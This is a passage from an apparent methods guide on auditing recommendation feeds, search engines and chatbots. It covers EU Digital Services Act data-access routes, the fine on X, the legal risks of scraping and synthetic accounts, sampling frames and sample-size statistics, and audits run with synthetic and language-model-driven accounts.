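METR took no payment, but it accepted free API credits and used about $400,000 worth. It acknowledged that it had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. An auditor negotiating similar access could copy two of METR's safeguards. OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could publish the scope and main terms, and METR opened its report by stating whether redactions had removed anything important to its conclusions.

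### The two routes under the Digital Services Act

Under Article 40 of the DSA, researchers don't have to rely on an invitation to study platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. By September 2026 the Commission had designated about 25 platforms, according to Bruns, and also ChatGPT, which it classed as a search engine because the law has no category for large AI services.

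The article provides two routes:

| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Whatever is publicly accessible on the service | Internal data, such as recommendation histories and company documents |
| Who decides | The platform | A national regulator |
| Must the researcher belong to a research organisation? | No | Yes |
| In effect since | 2023 | October 2025 |

Under both routes, researchers must study systemic risks in the EU, be independent of commercial interests and protect the data adequately. They can live outside the EU. For the body-image audit, they could get public videos and their view counts under Article 40(12), but they would need internal data to find out which videos the feed showed to real 16-year-olds.

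### Public data and the fine on X

Researchers who want public data apply directly to the platform, usually for API access. In the first year, applicants encountered inconsistent forms, stalled requests and poor-quality data, according to a policy paper from the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre.

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the DSA. It found that X's paid checkmark deceived users, that its advertising archive was inadequate and that X obstructed researchers' access to public data (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The obstruction accounted for €40 million of the fine, according to *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026), which analyses a partly redacted copy of the decision released by US House Republicans.

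For five months after the obligation took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 its acceptance rate was 4.7%. X mentioned only three employees who assessed requests, all of them part-time. It sometimes asked an applicant for more information on one point and then rejected the application on another.

X also interpreted the law narrowly. It turned away researchers outside the EU and objected to projects that studied how people used X rather than how X's own systems worked. The Commission rejected both positions. It accepted, for example, that collecting posts about elections around the world can help researchers understand threats to elections in the EU. It also decided that X could not charge researchers for this access. X's offer to researchers matched its "Pro" API tier, which anyone could buy for $5,000 or more a month.

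X had 90 working days to correct its breaches of the rules on advertising data and researcher access, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The required changes included free API access, a way to request larger quotas and an end to the contractual ban on scraping by eligible researchers.

In October 2025 the Commission had also issued preliminary findings that Meta's and TikTok's procedures made it too difficult for researchers to obtain public data. Preliminary findings set out a suspected breach, and the company can respond before any final decision. Meta has since settled a different part of its case, which concerns tools for reporting posts and contesting moderation decisions (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). In May,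 the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) listed enforcement on public data, including several open proceedings, commitments from AliExpress and the fine on X, but no final decision against Meta or TikTok.

### Internal data for vetted researchers

The procedure for internal data is slower and more formal:

1. The researcher checks whether public data would be enough. Ireland's media regulator requires this step, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.
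2. The researcher works out which data to request. Platforms must publish catalogues of what they hold, but Bruns reports that these remain superficial.
3. The researcher applies through an EU portal, either to the regulator in their own country or to the one in the country where the platform has its EU base. Each platform requires a separate application.
4. The regulator in the platform's home country decides. For most of the largest platforms, that is Coimisiún na Meán.
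5. If it approves the application, the regulator sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data on the researcher's behalf, as Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains.

Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, request only the data their research needs, protect that data, study systemic risk in the EU or measures to reduce it, and publish the results free of charge.

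One early refusal shows how strictly a regulator can apply these conditions. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their team's request for TikTok data on paid political content, prompted by Romania's 2024 presidential election, in *If at first you don't succeed*. They wanted public posts that TikTok's research API did not reliably provide, along with internal material such as reported content and TikTok's enforcement guidelines. They applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and received the Irish regulator's refusal on 19 February 2026.

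The application failed on five of the seven conditions, even though two members of the team had taken part in a pilot for the procedure. The researchers worked full time at two Dutch universities, but the regulator found that they had not proved their status because their documents were not in one of its official languages. It also wanted more evidence of commercial independence and data security, a better justification for the data and periods requested, and a clearer account of what the team would publish.

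Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that they had written their application like a grant proposal when it should have been a legal document. They advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. A project across several universities may also need contracts that settle who is liable if data leak. Goanta and Iamnitchi applied before the Dutch and Irish regulators had published much of their guidance, so later applicants have more to work from.

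The European Commission says regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. According to Bruns, they had approved none by mid-September. An auditor who needs an answer within a year should therefore rely on an outside test and treat internal data as a possible addition. For the body-image audit, a narrow request might cover a random sample of videos recommended in Germany in February to accounts with declared ages of 16 and 30, without user names or account numbers. This would be easier to defend as proportionate than a request for complete viewing histories.

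Data protection law adds further requirements, since even public posts can contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, adopted on 17 September 2026, explain how the DSA fits with the EU's general data protection law. They have sections on recommender systems, minors and risk assessment, but none on researcher access under Article 40. Under the guidelines, platforms must offer feeds with and without profiling on equal terms and should not nudge users towards the profiled one, both of which auditors can test.

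### Legal risks of scraping and synthetic accounts

Auditors who cannot get data through these routes often scrape pages or create synthetic accounts, and both usually violate a platform's terms of service.

An older fear among researchers in the United States was that violating a website's terms would be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. Christian Sandvig and other researchers went to court over plans that included creating fictitious accounts on hiring websites to test for discrimination. In 2020 a federal court held that violating a consumer website's terms is not in itself a crime under the act. The Supreme Court interpreted the act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* the next year, but left open whether a contract alone can make access unauthorised.

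A company can still sue for breach of contract. In 2022, an appeals court held that the data company hiQ probably did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by scraping public LinkedIn profiles. Later that year, a trial court found that LinkedIn's user agreement prohibited hiQ's scraping and its contractors' use of fake profiles. Using synthetic accounts carries more contractual risk than scraping public pages while logged out, because anyone who opens an account has to accept the terms.

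Even the threat of a lawsuit can deter researchers, who rarely have a company's legal budget. Marsh and Seiling describe X as especially aggressive in suing researchers, and note that Facebook threatened the research group AlgorithmWatch in 2021. They also report a concern that researchers who sign a platform's API terms may face extra liability if they also scrape the platform. Auditors who expect to use both methods would benefit from legal advice before signing.

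EU law gives some researchers who scrape stronger protection. In its decision on X, the Commission found that a contractual ban on independent access to public data directly contradicts Article 40(12). Eligible researchers may scrape without asking first, because waiting for permission could cause undue delay. They still have to protect personal data, and the platform may detect and block them. If blocked, they would need to show that they meet the conditions and ask the platform to unblock their IP address. It is unclear how a researcher could challenge an unjustified refusal.

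Synthetic accounts are less clearly protected, because the Commission's reasoning concerns data publicly accessible on the service. A feed personalised for an account with a false age may not qualify, even if every video in it is public. The protection also applies only to services large enough to fall under the DSA's strictest rules, and only to research on systemic risks in the EU.

A safe harbour would set conditions under which a company could not punish researchers. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, who asked AI developers to commit to protecting good-faith safety research from lawsuits and account suspensions. Chatbot auditors need both protections, since a suspended account can end a study as effectively as a lawsuit. But a company that makes this promise voluntarily may also decide who counts as acting in good faith, unless it gives that decision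 to someone independent.

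## Drawing a sample of content, questions and users

An auditor's access also determines which videos, questions or accounts they can choose from. The list or procedure they draw a sample from is called the sampling frame. If the frame leaves out part of what people see, the audit has coverage error, which a larger sample doesn't reduce. For example, an auditor who looks for body-image videos by searching TikTok for "weight loss" will miss gym videos whose captions never mention weight, even after collecting another thousand results.

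Outsiders mostly use five frames:

| Frame | What it leaves out | What it can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | Deleted and private posts | Share of uploads that are harmful |
| Keyword search | Posts without the chosen words, and often unpopular ones | What people find when they search for those words |
| Research API | Posts the company excludes, and posts that disappeared before the request | Content of the surviving public posts on a topic or from an account |
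| Crawl that follows recommendations | Anything with no path from the starting videos | What a viewer can reach from those videos |
| Real search queries | Queries the company does not publish | How a search engine responds to what people ask |

### Harmful items, harmful views and exposed people

Harmful items can make up a very different share of views than of items, because a few items get most of the views. *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure, 2023) reports that in a random sample of videos, only 13% had more than 1,000 views, and the top sixteen had over half of all the views.

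Suppose 10,000 videos have 10 million views in total, and 100 of the videos are harmful. The harmful share of items is 1%. If the harmful videos have 20,000 views together, their share of views is 0.2%, but if one of them has a million views, it is at least 10%. The share of items describes what people upload and moderators have to find, while the share of views is closer to what the platform distributes.

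In *Majority Rules*, Matsumoto, Coehlo and colleagues (2026) compared the share of TikTok videos that took a given position with the share of views those videos received. They collected about 1.2 million US videos on abortion and the Israel/Hamas conflict and labelled a sample of more than 3,800 by hand. Pro-Israel videos made up 8.4% of videos about the conflict but received 12.0% of the views, so they averaged about 1.4 times as many views as videos about the conflict overall. For videos opposing abortion, the two shares were nearly equal, at 3.2% and 3.0%.

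Neither share shows how many people are affected. If 1% of views go to harmful videos, every user may see one such video in a hundred, or 1% of users may see nothing else. To tell these cases apart, an auditor needs records from real users, and those who volunteer them may differ from everyone else.

A count without a total can also mislead. Zuckerman (2023), in *How big is YouTube?*, calls this the "denominator problem" and cites as an example a report by the campaign group Avaaz that found 3.8 billion views of COVID misinformation on Facebook in a year. If each of Facebook's 3 billion users saw 100 items a day, those views would make up about one in every 29,000.

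### Guessing identifiers at random

Every public video has an address, and an auditor who guesses addresses at random doesn't depend on the platform's ranking to choose the sample. A YouTube identifier has 11 characters. Each of the first ten can take 64 values and the last can take 16, which gives 2⁶⁴ (18.4 quintillion) possibilities. The success rate also reveals the size of the platform:

number of videos = 2⁶⁴ × hits / identifiers tried

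One hit per 1.4 billion identifiers implies about 13 billion videos, which was roughly Zuckerman's estimate in 2023.

Trying YouTube video identifiers one at a time would take far too long. McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Dialing for Videos*, found shortcuts that let them test about 32,000 at once, but collecting some 10,000 videos still took several months. A faster method is to search for short random prefixes. When an identifier contains a hyphen, YouTube's search engine indexes the part before it separately, so a prefix can turn up a matching video. Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026), in *TubeStats and TokStats*, report that this method gives similar results in only a few hours.

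On TikTok, the first half of each video's identifier records the second at which the user posted it. Zheng and colleagues pick a random second and try tens of thousands of values for the other half, which takes months for a full sample. For a short period, an auditor can instead use the method in *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2026), which retrieves more than 99% of posts from a chosen time range. The researchers used it to collect a full hour of posts, plus one minute from each hour of a day. Even a nearly complete hour of posts may not be typical of the year.

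Random identifiers are the best sampling frame for claims about what is uploaded, but they are inefficient for studying what people see. The median YouTube video had 39 views in Zuckerman's data, so an auditor would spend most of the labelling budget on videos that almost nobody watched. A random sample is still useful as a baseline. For example, if a keyword search returns only videos with 1,000 to 10,000 views, all of them are in the top 10% of YouTube by views, according to Zheng and colleagues' data, which suggests that the search favours popular videos.

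Researchers may lose access to the sampling frame, since YouTube increasingly slows or blocks automated queries. Zheng and colleagues also restrict access to their lists of videos, because many uploaders expected only a small audience.

### Searching by keyword

A keyword sample depends first on the auditor's choice of words. Matsumoto and colleagues used 74 hashtags for abortion and 117 for the conflict. They added hashtags found in the descriptions of sampled videos and left out #war because it brought in too much unrelated material. When they checked the sample, they found no sign that they had missed a large amount of content from either side, but any hashtag list misses people who post without hashtags.

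The platform then decides which matches to return. In *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Return That*, Efstratiou (2025) ran the same YouTube searches 16 times over 12 weeks. The searches covered six past events, such as the Brexit referendum, so the results should hardly have changed. But for some topics, the Jaccard similarity between the first list and later ones fell to about 0.3. At that level, two lists of 700 videos share about 320.

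YouTube's limit of 500 results per search can't explain this inconsistency, because Efstratiou searched hour by hour and no hour returned more than 31 videos. Shorter and better-liked videos appeared more consistently. Searches for the Higgs boson, the topic with by far the fewest matching videos, gave the most stable results. Efstratiou therefore suggests dividing a broad topic into narrower ones and, where possible, requesting videos by identifier instead of searching for them.

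The collection tool also affects which content ends up in the sample. For *WhichTok?*, Jeon, Moy and colleagues (2026) sent identical queries to TikTok's Research API and to Apify, a commercial scraping service. For hashtags and keywords, the two sets of videos did not overlap. They also differed in age and popularity, which suggests that they were not just small random samples from the same huge pool. By default the API returns the newest videos first, so its results for the keyword "fyp" covered only six minutes. Apify's results for the same keyword spanned at least five years, and its videos generally had far more views and likes.

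Jeon and colleagues could not say whether Apify or the API was more biased because they had no full list of TikTok videos. Apify collects what TikTok's website displays, so it is better for supporting claims about what searchers find. The API is better for claims about what people post, if the auditor checks which dates the results cover.

### What research APIs return

An official API may not work as its documentation suggests. TikTok's API has a setting for returning videos in random order, but when Jeon and colleagues used it, each request stopped after its first page, so they received only about 10% of the number of videos they wanted. Zheng and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which more than 55% of the "random" videos dated from Saturdays.

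Other gaps affect particular dates or kinds of data. For 12 days in October and November 2023, the API returned only errors, so Matsumoto and colleagues have no videos from those days of the conflict. Bai and Gu (2026) found in *Harnessing Big Data Hindered by Bias* that the API gave lower view counts than manual collection and supplied transcripts for about 10% of the content, more often for American male creators. An auditor who classified videos by their transcripts would therefore start with a skewed sample.

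Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, tested coverage directly by looking up posts that feeds had already shown. They ran one synthetic account on TikTok's For You feed and one on Instagram's Explore feed during the campaigns for the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 German federal election. Both accounts followed political accounts and liked posts that a language model had flagged as relevant. In more than 200 hours of scrolling, the researchers saved over 4,000 posts and all the data that the platforms sent to the browser.

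Between March and June 2025, researchers looked for the same posts in TikTok's Research API and in Meta's equivalent, the Meta Content Library. They could look up TikTok videos by their ordinary identifiers. The Meta Content Library doesn't use Instagram's identifiers, so they matched Instagram posts by account and caption, and checked those with missing or duplicate captions by hand.

They could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. For those posts, the tools offered 17% of TikTok's metadata fields and 42% of Instagram's.

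The metadata figures rest on less evidence than the figures for posts. The TikTok figure comes from another team's comparison in July 2023, which counted 32 fields in the API and 186 on the website. The Instagram figure comes from a single post, for which the API offered 100 of 236 fields. Many of the missing fields may be useless to an auditor, but the names of some suggest that they record whether Meta had reviewed a post, discouraged people from sharing it or detected AI-generated material.

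Much of the loss on Instagram seems to come from a rule about account size. Meta's library at first gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, and 49% of the recorded posts came from smaller accounts. Meta lowered the threshold to 1,000 in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. Only 2.5% of the posts came from accounts with fewer than 100 followers, so the loss today is probably much smaller than half. It is unclear why about half the posts were still missing in spring 2025, when the 1,000-follower threshold should have excluded only 11%.

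Disappearing posts may explain most of the loss on TikTok. In three checks over about two weeks, the share of recorded posts that were no longer online rose from 18% to 23%. At least 32% of the missing posts had more than 100,000 plays. By the last check, only 54% of the political posts were still online, compared with 79% of the others. Political posts made up 9.7% of the feed as recorded, but an auditor who used only the posts still online would have put their share at 6.8%.

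Neither tool covers live streams or Instagram's short-lived Stories, and TikTok's also excludes posts by users under 18. Those users created only 0.6% of the recorded TikTok posts, but an audit of teenagers' body-image videos could miss a much larger share of the relevant videos.

Request limits restrict the tools further. Meta allowed 1,000 queries and 500,000 comments a week, while the ten most discussed posts in the recordings had between 240,000 and 3.2 million comments each.

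Bekavac and Mayer used only one account per platform, and both accounts had political interests, so the gaps may be very different for other topics. But posts on any topic can be deleted before they are collected, so an auditor who wants to know what a feed showed should save each post when it appears and use the API only to add information later.

### Following recommendations

In a crawl, the auditor starts from a few "seed" videos, collects the videos that the platform recommends beside them, and repeats the process from those. A crawl can support a claim such as "a viewer can get from a popular fitness video to one promoting starvation in three clicks", but it can't show how many viewers take that path. The result depends on the choice of seeds, and recommendations favour popular material. According to Zuckerman, YouTube tends to recommend videos with at least 10,000 views, which make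 up about 4% of all videos.

Crawls have also become harder. Efstratiou notes that YouTube removed related videos from its API in 2023. On TikTok, Jeon and colleagues requested 100 related videos for each seed from two scrapers, which returned 15% and 32% of them. The two sets had almost no videos in common, so another team could easily repeat the crawl and get different results.

Coverage is much easier when everyone sees the same feed. Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, saved the top 100 posts on Reddit's r/popular every two minutes for about 11 months. They collected 134,661 different posts and drew 10,000 at random for analysis. Posts stayed in the top 100 for about six hours on average, so saving the list every two minutes could have missed few of them. The sampling frame is close to complete for the top of that feed, but it excludes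 posts below rank 100 and Reddit's personalised feeds.

### Questions people ask and questions researchers write

An audit of a search engine or chatbot needs a sample of questions. Companies hold the full records of what people type, so researchers often write their own questions, which can differ from real ones in form and topic.

The way queries are phrased can greatly affect an audit's results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery took 55,393 trending US queries from Google's public Trends page over 40 days in March and April 2026 and submitted them to Google. An AI Overview appeared for 13.7% of all the queries, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest. These figures imply that only about 8% of the queries were questions, so a researcher who tested only full questions could wrongly conclude that Google answers most searches with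 AI.

Topic also matters, because AI Overviews were less common for politically sensitive categories. If researchers wrote a set of election questions, the question form would make AI Overviews more likely and the topic would make them less likely, and the auditor could not assume that these distortions cancel out.

Trending queries are searches that are popular or rising quickly, so they would probably miss a teenager's private question about skipping meals. Xu and colleagues' 13.7% is also a share of distinct queries, not of searches, so a query that a million people typed counts the same as one that a thousand people typed.

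An auditor who has to invent questions can limit the claim to those questions. For example, the auditor can report that a chatbot recommended a fasting diet in response to 12% of 300 invented questions about weight, but can't apply that figure to all conversations about weight. Asking each question several times, as an auditor must when answers vary, improves the estimate for those 300 questions but doesn't make them more typical of what users ask.

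### How many items and accounts an audit needs

Once the frame is settled, the required sample size depends on how common the harm is and how precise the estimate has to be. For a single prevalence p and a margin of error d, the number of independent items is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

To measure a prevalence of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points at 95% confidence, an auditor needs:

n = 3.84 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.002² ≈ 9,500

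Halving the margin to 0.1 points would take four times as many items, about 38,000.

A rare harm may not appear in the sample at all. If an auditor labels 3,000 random videos and finds no cases, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%. At that rate, the chance of finding none is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A convenient approximation for the upper 95% limit after zero cases is:

upper limit ≈ 3 / n

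Finding no examples of a harm in a random sample of 3,000 videos would be weak evidence that YouTube was free of it, because up to about 0.1% of videos could still contain it (at 95% confidence). By Zuckerman's estimate, people posted more than 4 billion videos to YouTube in 2023, so 0.1% would be more than 4 million videos.

Both formulas assume independent items, so they need a correction when many videos come from the same account. Its size depends on the within-account correlation, ρ, which measures how much more alike two videos from the same account are than two from different accounts. If each account sees m videos, the effective sample size is:

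effective n = total videos / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Suppose 40 accounts see 250 videos each and the correlation ρ is 0.05. The total is 10,000 videos, but the divisor is 1 + 249 × 0.05 = 13.45, so they carry about as much information as 740 independent ones. Running the same accounts for longer barely helps, because the effective sample can never exceed 40 / 0.05 = 800. Spreading the 10,000 videos over 400 accounts, with 25 each, would raise the effective sample to about 4,500.

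In the body-image audit, distinguishing 4% from 2% required 1,140 independent impressions per group. With the same correlation and 250 videos per account, each age group needs about 15,300 impressions, or 62 accounts. The auditor can estimate ρ from a pilot, but assuming a rough value of 0.05 is safer than assuming zero.

### Oversampling rare harms and weighting the results

In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the frame into groups, called strata, and samples each one separately. This makes it possible to oversample a stratum where the harm is likely to be common. The overall estimate then has to weight each stratum by its share of the whole frame:

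overall prevalence = Σ (share of frame × prevalence in stratum)

Suppose a frame contains a million videos, of which 20,000 have a caption that mentions dieting. The auditor labels 1,000 videos from each stratum:

| Stratum | Videos in frame | Labelled | Harmful | Videos each labelled one represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions dieting | 20,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 20 |
| All others | 980,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 980 |

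The raw share of harmful videos, 305 out of 2,000 or 15%, describes only the auditor's sample. The weighted estimate is 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 0.5%, or about 1.1%.

The oversampling produced 305 harmful videos to study, compared with about 22 in a simple random sample of 2,000. It hardly improved the estimate of prevalence, reducing the standard error only from 0.23 to 0.22 percentage points. Nearly half of all harmful videos are in the large stratum, where the estimate depends on just five cases, so one labelling mistake there would move the overall result by about 0.1 points. If prevalence is the main goal, labelling about 230 videos from the dieting stratum and 1,770 from the large one would be better, because it would reduce the standard error to about 0.18 points.

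*TubeCensus* (2026) used stratification to deal with very unequal channels. The researchers divided a list of 106 million YouTube channels, most of them obscure, into 17 strata by the number of captures of each channel in their dataset, and drew 2,000 channels from each stratum. They then weighted the results, because otherwise the heavily archived channels would have counted for far too much. The weighted average was 46.3 videos per channel, with a standard error of 2.3. This implied that the listed channels held between 4.4 and 5.3 billion videos, or about 30–36% of YouTube.

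To estimate the harmful share of views, an auditor can stratify videos by view count and label all of the most viewed ones. A random sample of items would make that estimate depend heavily on a few popular videos, as the sixteen in the YouTube sample show. Within each stratum, the auditor then has to add up views instead of counting videos.

Weighting can also correct a set of search queries that contains too many questions. If half of an auditor's queries were questions, 37% of the queries would return AI Overviews at the rates Xu and colleagues reported. Weighting the questions at 8% and the other queries at 92% brings the figure back to about 14%. This works only if the auditor knows the real proportions and has tested both kinds of query, because weighting can't make up for queries that the sample left out.

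## Testing feeds with synthetic accounts

Synthetic accounts are useful because the auditor controls everything they do. If two groups of accounts behave alike and differ only in their declared age, a consistent difference between their feeds is evidence that the platform responds to age. Feeds also differ for many other reasons, and auditors spend most of their effort ruling these out. Using synthetic accounts usually violates a platform's terms of service, which carries the legal risks described earlier.

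### Setting up and running the accounts

The body-image audit needs about 62 accounts with a declared age of 16 and as many with a declared age of 30. The procedure is much the same for any feed:

1. Create the accounts. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, opened TikTok accounts on simulated Android phones. They first reset the app's data and the phone's advertising identifier, which could have linked a new account to an old one. They also skipped TikTok's question about interests and refused it access to the phone's contacts.
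2. Fix the device, place and language. Kaplan and colleagues tested the app because about two thirds of TikTok's traffic comes from mobile devices and the website long lacked many of the app's features. To set the place, auditors usually send traffic through a proxy server, a computer whose internet address the platform sees instead of their own.
3. Train an interest, if the claim requires one. The body-image accounts only scroll, so they skip this step. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, had accounts search for an assigned topic, then watch, like and bookmark 25 matching videos and wait a day.
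4. Vary one factor. The two age groups must scroll at the same hours and speed, for example.
5. Record every item shown, with its position and the time. Recording must not affect the feed. Kaplan and colleagues read each video's details from the app's network traffic, because tapping "Share" to get a link could look like interest.
6. Compare the results with those of control accounts that ran at the same time.

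An auditor should also check that the training worked. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) trained 25 accounts to appear left- or right-leaning, then inspected the videos TikTok recommended to them. The study retrained accounts whose feeds did not show the intended leaning and excluded those that still failed. Results from the remaining accounts apply only to users whose feeds reflect their politics.

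Varying only one factor is harder once accounts have a history. Two accounts with the same interest soon see different videos, so their histories diverge. Kaplan and colleagues solved this by "cloning" accounts. They replayed one account's network traffic from other accounts, which gave all of them the same viewing history. TikTok then treated the clones indistinguishably.

Researchers used cloned accounts to test whether TikTok users can get rid of a topic. An account watched every video about cooking, fitness or sports betting among 200 recommendations. Some of its clones then skipped such videos, while others marked them "Not Interested". Both actions reduced the topic's share of the feed. "Not Interested" usually worked better, although TikTok hides the button in a menu. When clones started watching the topic again, it often came to dominate their feeds.

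### Measuring noise with identical accounts

Two accounts can receive different results even if the auditor treats them identically. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, studied this noise on Google and Bing in 2012 and 2013. They found that search engines constantly update their indexes, different data centres return different results, and companies run experiments on some users. An earlier search can also affect the next one. For example, a search from Boston for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters brought up its shops in Hawaii when it followed a search for "hawaii".

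The researchers removed as much noise as they could. All accounts sent the same query at the same moment to the same server address, then waited 11 minutes before the next query. To measure the remaining noise, they added a duplicate account to every experiment. For gender, they created one male account, one female account, one account marked "other" and a second female account. The two female accounts did the same things at the same time, so any difference between their results had to be noise. The effect of a factor is whatever exceeds that noise:

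effect = difference(test account, control) − difference(control, its duplicate)

Suppose two identical 16-year-olds' accounts have 32% of their videos in common, while a 16-year-old's account and a 30-year-old's account have 30% in common. The first pair differs in 68% of videos and the second in 70%, so the age effect is 2 percentage points. Without the identical pair for comparison, the age effect would look much larger.

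Hannák and colleagues applied the same subtraction to 200 real Google users. The users' results differed from those of a fresh account 11.7 percentage points more often than two fresh accounts' results differed from each other. In the tests with synthetic accounts, only location and being logged in had a measurable effect, while declared age, gender and search history did not.

The duplicate has to run at the same time as the original, because if it runs a week later, the comparison also picks up a week of new videos. One pair may also be too few. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) compared the hashtags in the feeds of identically configured accounts. The average similarity was 11%, but ranged from 2% to 28%.

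With 62 accounts in each group, the body-image audit already contains many duplicates. The auditor can split the 16-year-olds' accounts into two random halves, calculate the gap between them and repeat this a thousand times. If random halves often differ by two points, a two-point gap between the age groups is weak evidence of an age effect.

### Choosing how the accounts behave

The simplest synthetic accounts only watch videos. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) used automated browsers on YouTube's news section during the 2022 French presidential campaign. Each browser opened a random video, let autoplay choose the next four and recorded the recommendations beside them. It never clicked, liked or searched after the first video. This method isolates YouTube's default path, but many people choose at least some of their videos.

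Other accounts follow rules, such as watching any video with a hashtag from a list. *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The reward rose as TikTok's recommendations came closer to a chosen topic and mood. TikTok showed the program twice as much negative mental-health content as it showed a control account. This result shows how far an account designed to steer the feed can push it, but not what a typical teenager sees.

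Language models can respond to posts that fixed rules don't cover. Pecher and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to check, from each video's description and transcript, whether the video matched the account's topic and opinion. The account watched, liked and bookmarked every matching video and skipped the rest. In a more ambitious design, the model plays a character and chooses what the account does.

### Language models as users of X

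In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) tested this design on X for 24 days, starting on Election Day, 5 November 2024. They wrote 14 personas, each with an age, gender, location, race, education and political type, and planned 80 accounts for each. The abstract gives the planned total of 1,120 accounts, but according to the appendix, only 826 got through X's verification checks during sign-up. These accounts recorded more than 200,000 exposures to posts.

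GPT-4o received the persona's description with every post and chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The researchers assigned each persona's accounts to four conditions. In one, the accounts kept the persona's own details. Each of the other three changed one signal visible to X: the location of the internet address, the date of birth or the gender suggested by the display name. GPT-4o's instructions stayed the same, so an account could behave like a 25-year-old progressive while registered with X as a 55-year-old.

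The quantity they wanted to estimate is the response to a signal with behaviour held fixed:

Δπ(s₁, s₀) = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

π is the rule for choosing actions, in this case GPT-4o with one persona's description. S is the signal that X receives, such as age 55 (s₁) or 25 (s₀). Y is the outcome, such as the share of toxic posts, and E is its average. If an auditor compared real users aged 25 and 55, both S and π would change, because the two groups also behave differently.

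Accounts with the same π can still act differently. If X shows the "older" account different posts, GPT-4o reacts to different posts, and X may then respond to those reactions. The formula counts this feedback as part of the effect.

**The algorithmic and chronological feeds.** Each account was due to spend four ten-minute sessions a day on the algorithmic For You feed and four on the Following feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first. Morosini and colleagues calculated how much more common each kind of post was in For You:

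amplification = (share in For You / share in Following − 1) × 100%

| Kind of post | Share of Following feed | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −1.4% | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% |
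| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| From authors with many followers | 64.5% | +3.4% | −11.0% | +38.4% |

The 39.2% increase in toxic posts raised their share of the feed from 3.9% to about 5.4%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 14% to 70%. The overall changes for left-leaning posts and for authors with many followers could be due to chance.

The right-leaning result has some support from another audit. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) cites a study by Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, who ran 120 synthetic accounts on X during the same election. They found that right-leaning accounts benefited most when X recommended posts from outside a user's network.

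These figures measure the effect of switching feeds, which is broader than the effect of ranking, because For You also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The Following feed isn't a neutral baseline either. GPT-4o chose which accounts to follow from X's own suggestions, and the resulting feeds contained more than twice as many right-leaning posts as left-leaning ones, although eight of the 14 personas leaned left.

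The researchers then tested whether each of three signals (age, gender and location) changed the gap between the two feeds. Averaged over all personas, the effect was significant at the 5% level in two of 18 tests (three signals and six kinds of post). An older declared age increased the gap for toxic posts by 0.8 percentage points, and a more urban location reduced the gap for polarising posts by 1.6 points. Neither result was significant after correction for the number of tests.

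An audit that reports only the average effect could miss unequal treatment of a particular group, because effects in opposite directions can offset each other. When the researchers estimated each persona separately, 26 of 252 effects were significant, about twice the 13 or so expected by chance. For all six kinds of post, joint tests also rejected the hypothesis that no persona responded to any signal.

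The evidence for these subgroup effects is suggestive at best, and Morosini and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. After the sign-up failures, each persona had only about 15 accounts per condition, and statistical tests can produce false positives too often with so few. Running the same tests on random splits of the unchanged accounts would show how often they find effects where none exist. One persona is also an accidental control, because its old and new locations were both in California and the proxy service set locations only by state. Any apparent location effect for that persona is probably noise.

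### Whether the model's own biases cancel

Morosini and colleagues argue that GPT-4o doesn't have to behave like a real person, because any additive bias disappears when they compare accounts with the same persona. A bias is additive if it shifts the outcome by the same amount, b, in both conditions. If r₁ and r₀ are the outcomes without the bias, then:

(r₁ + b) − (r₀ + b) = r₁ − r₀

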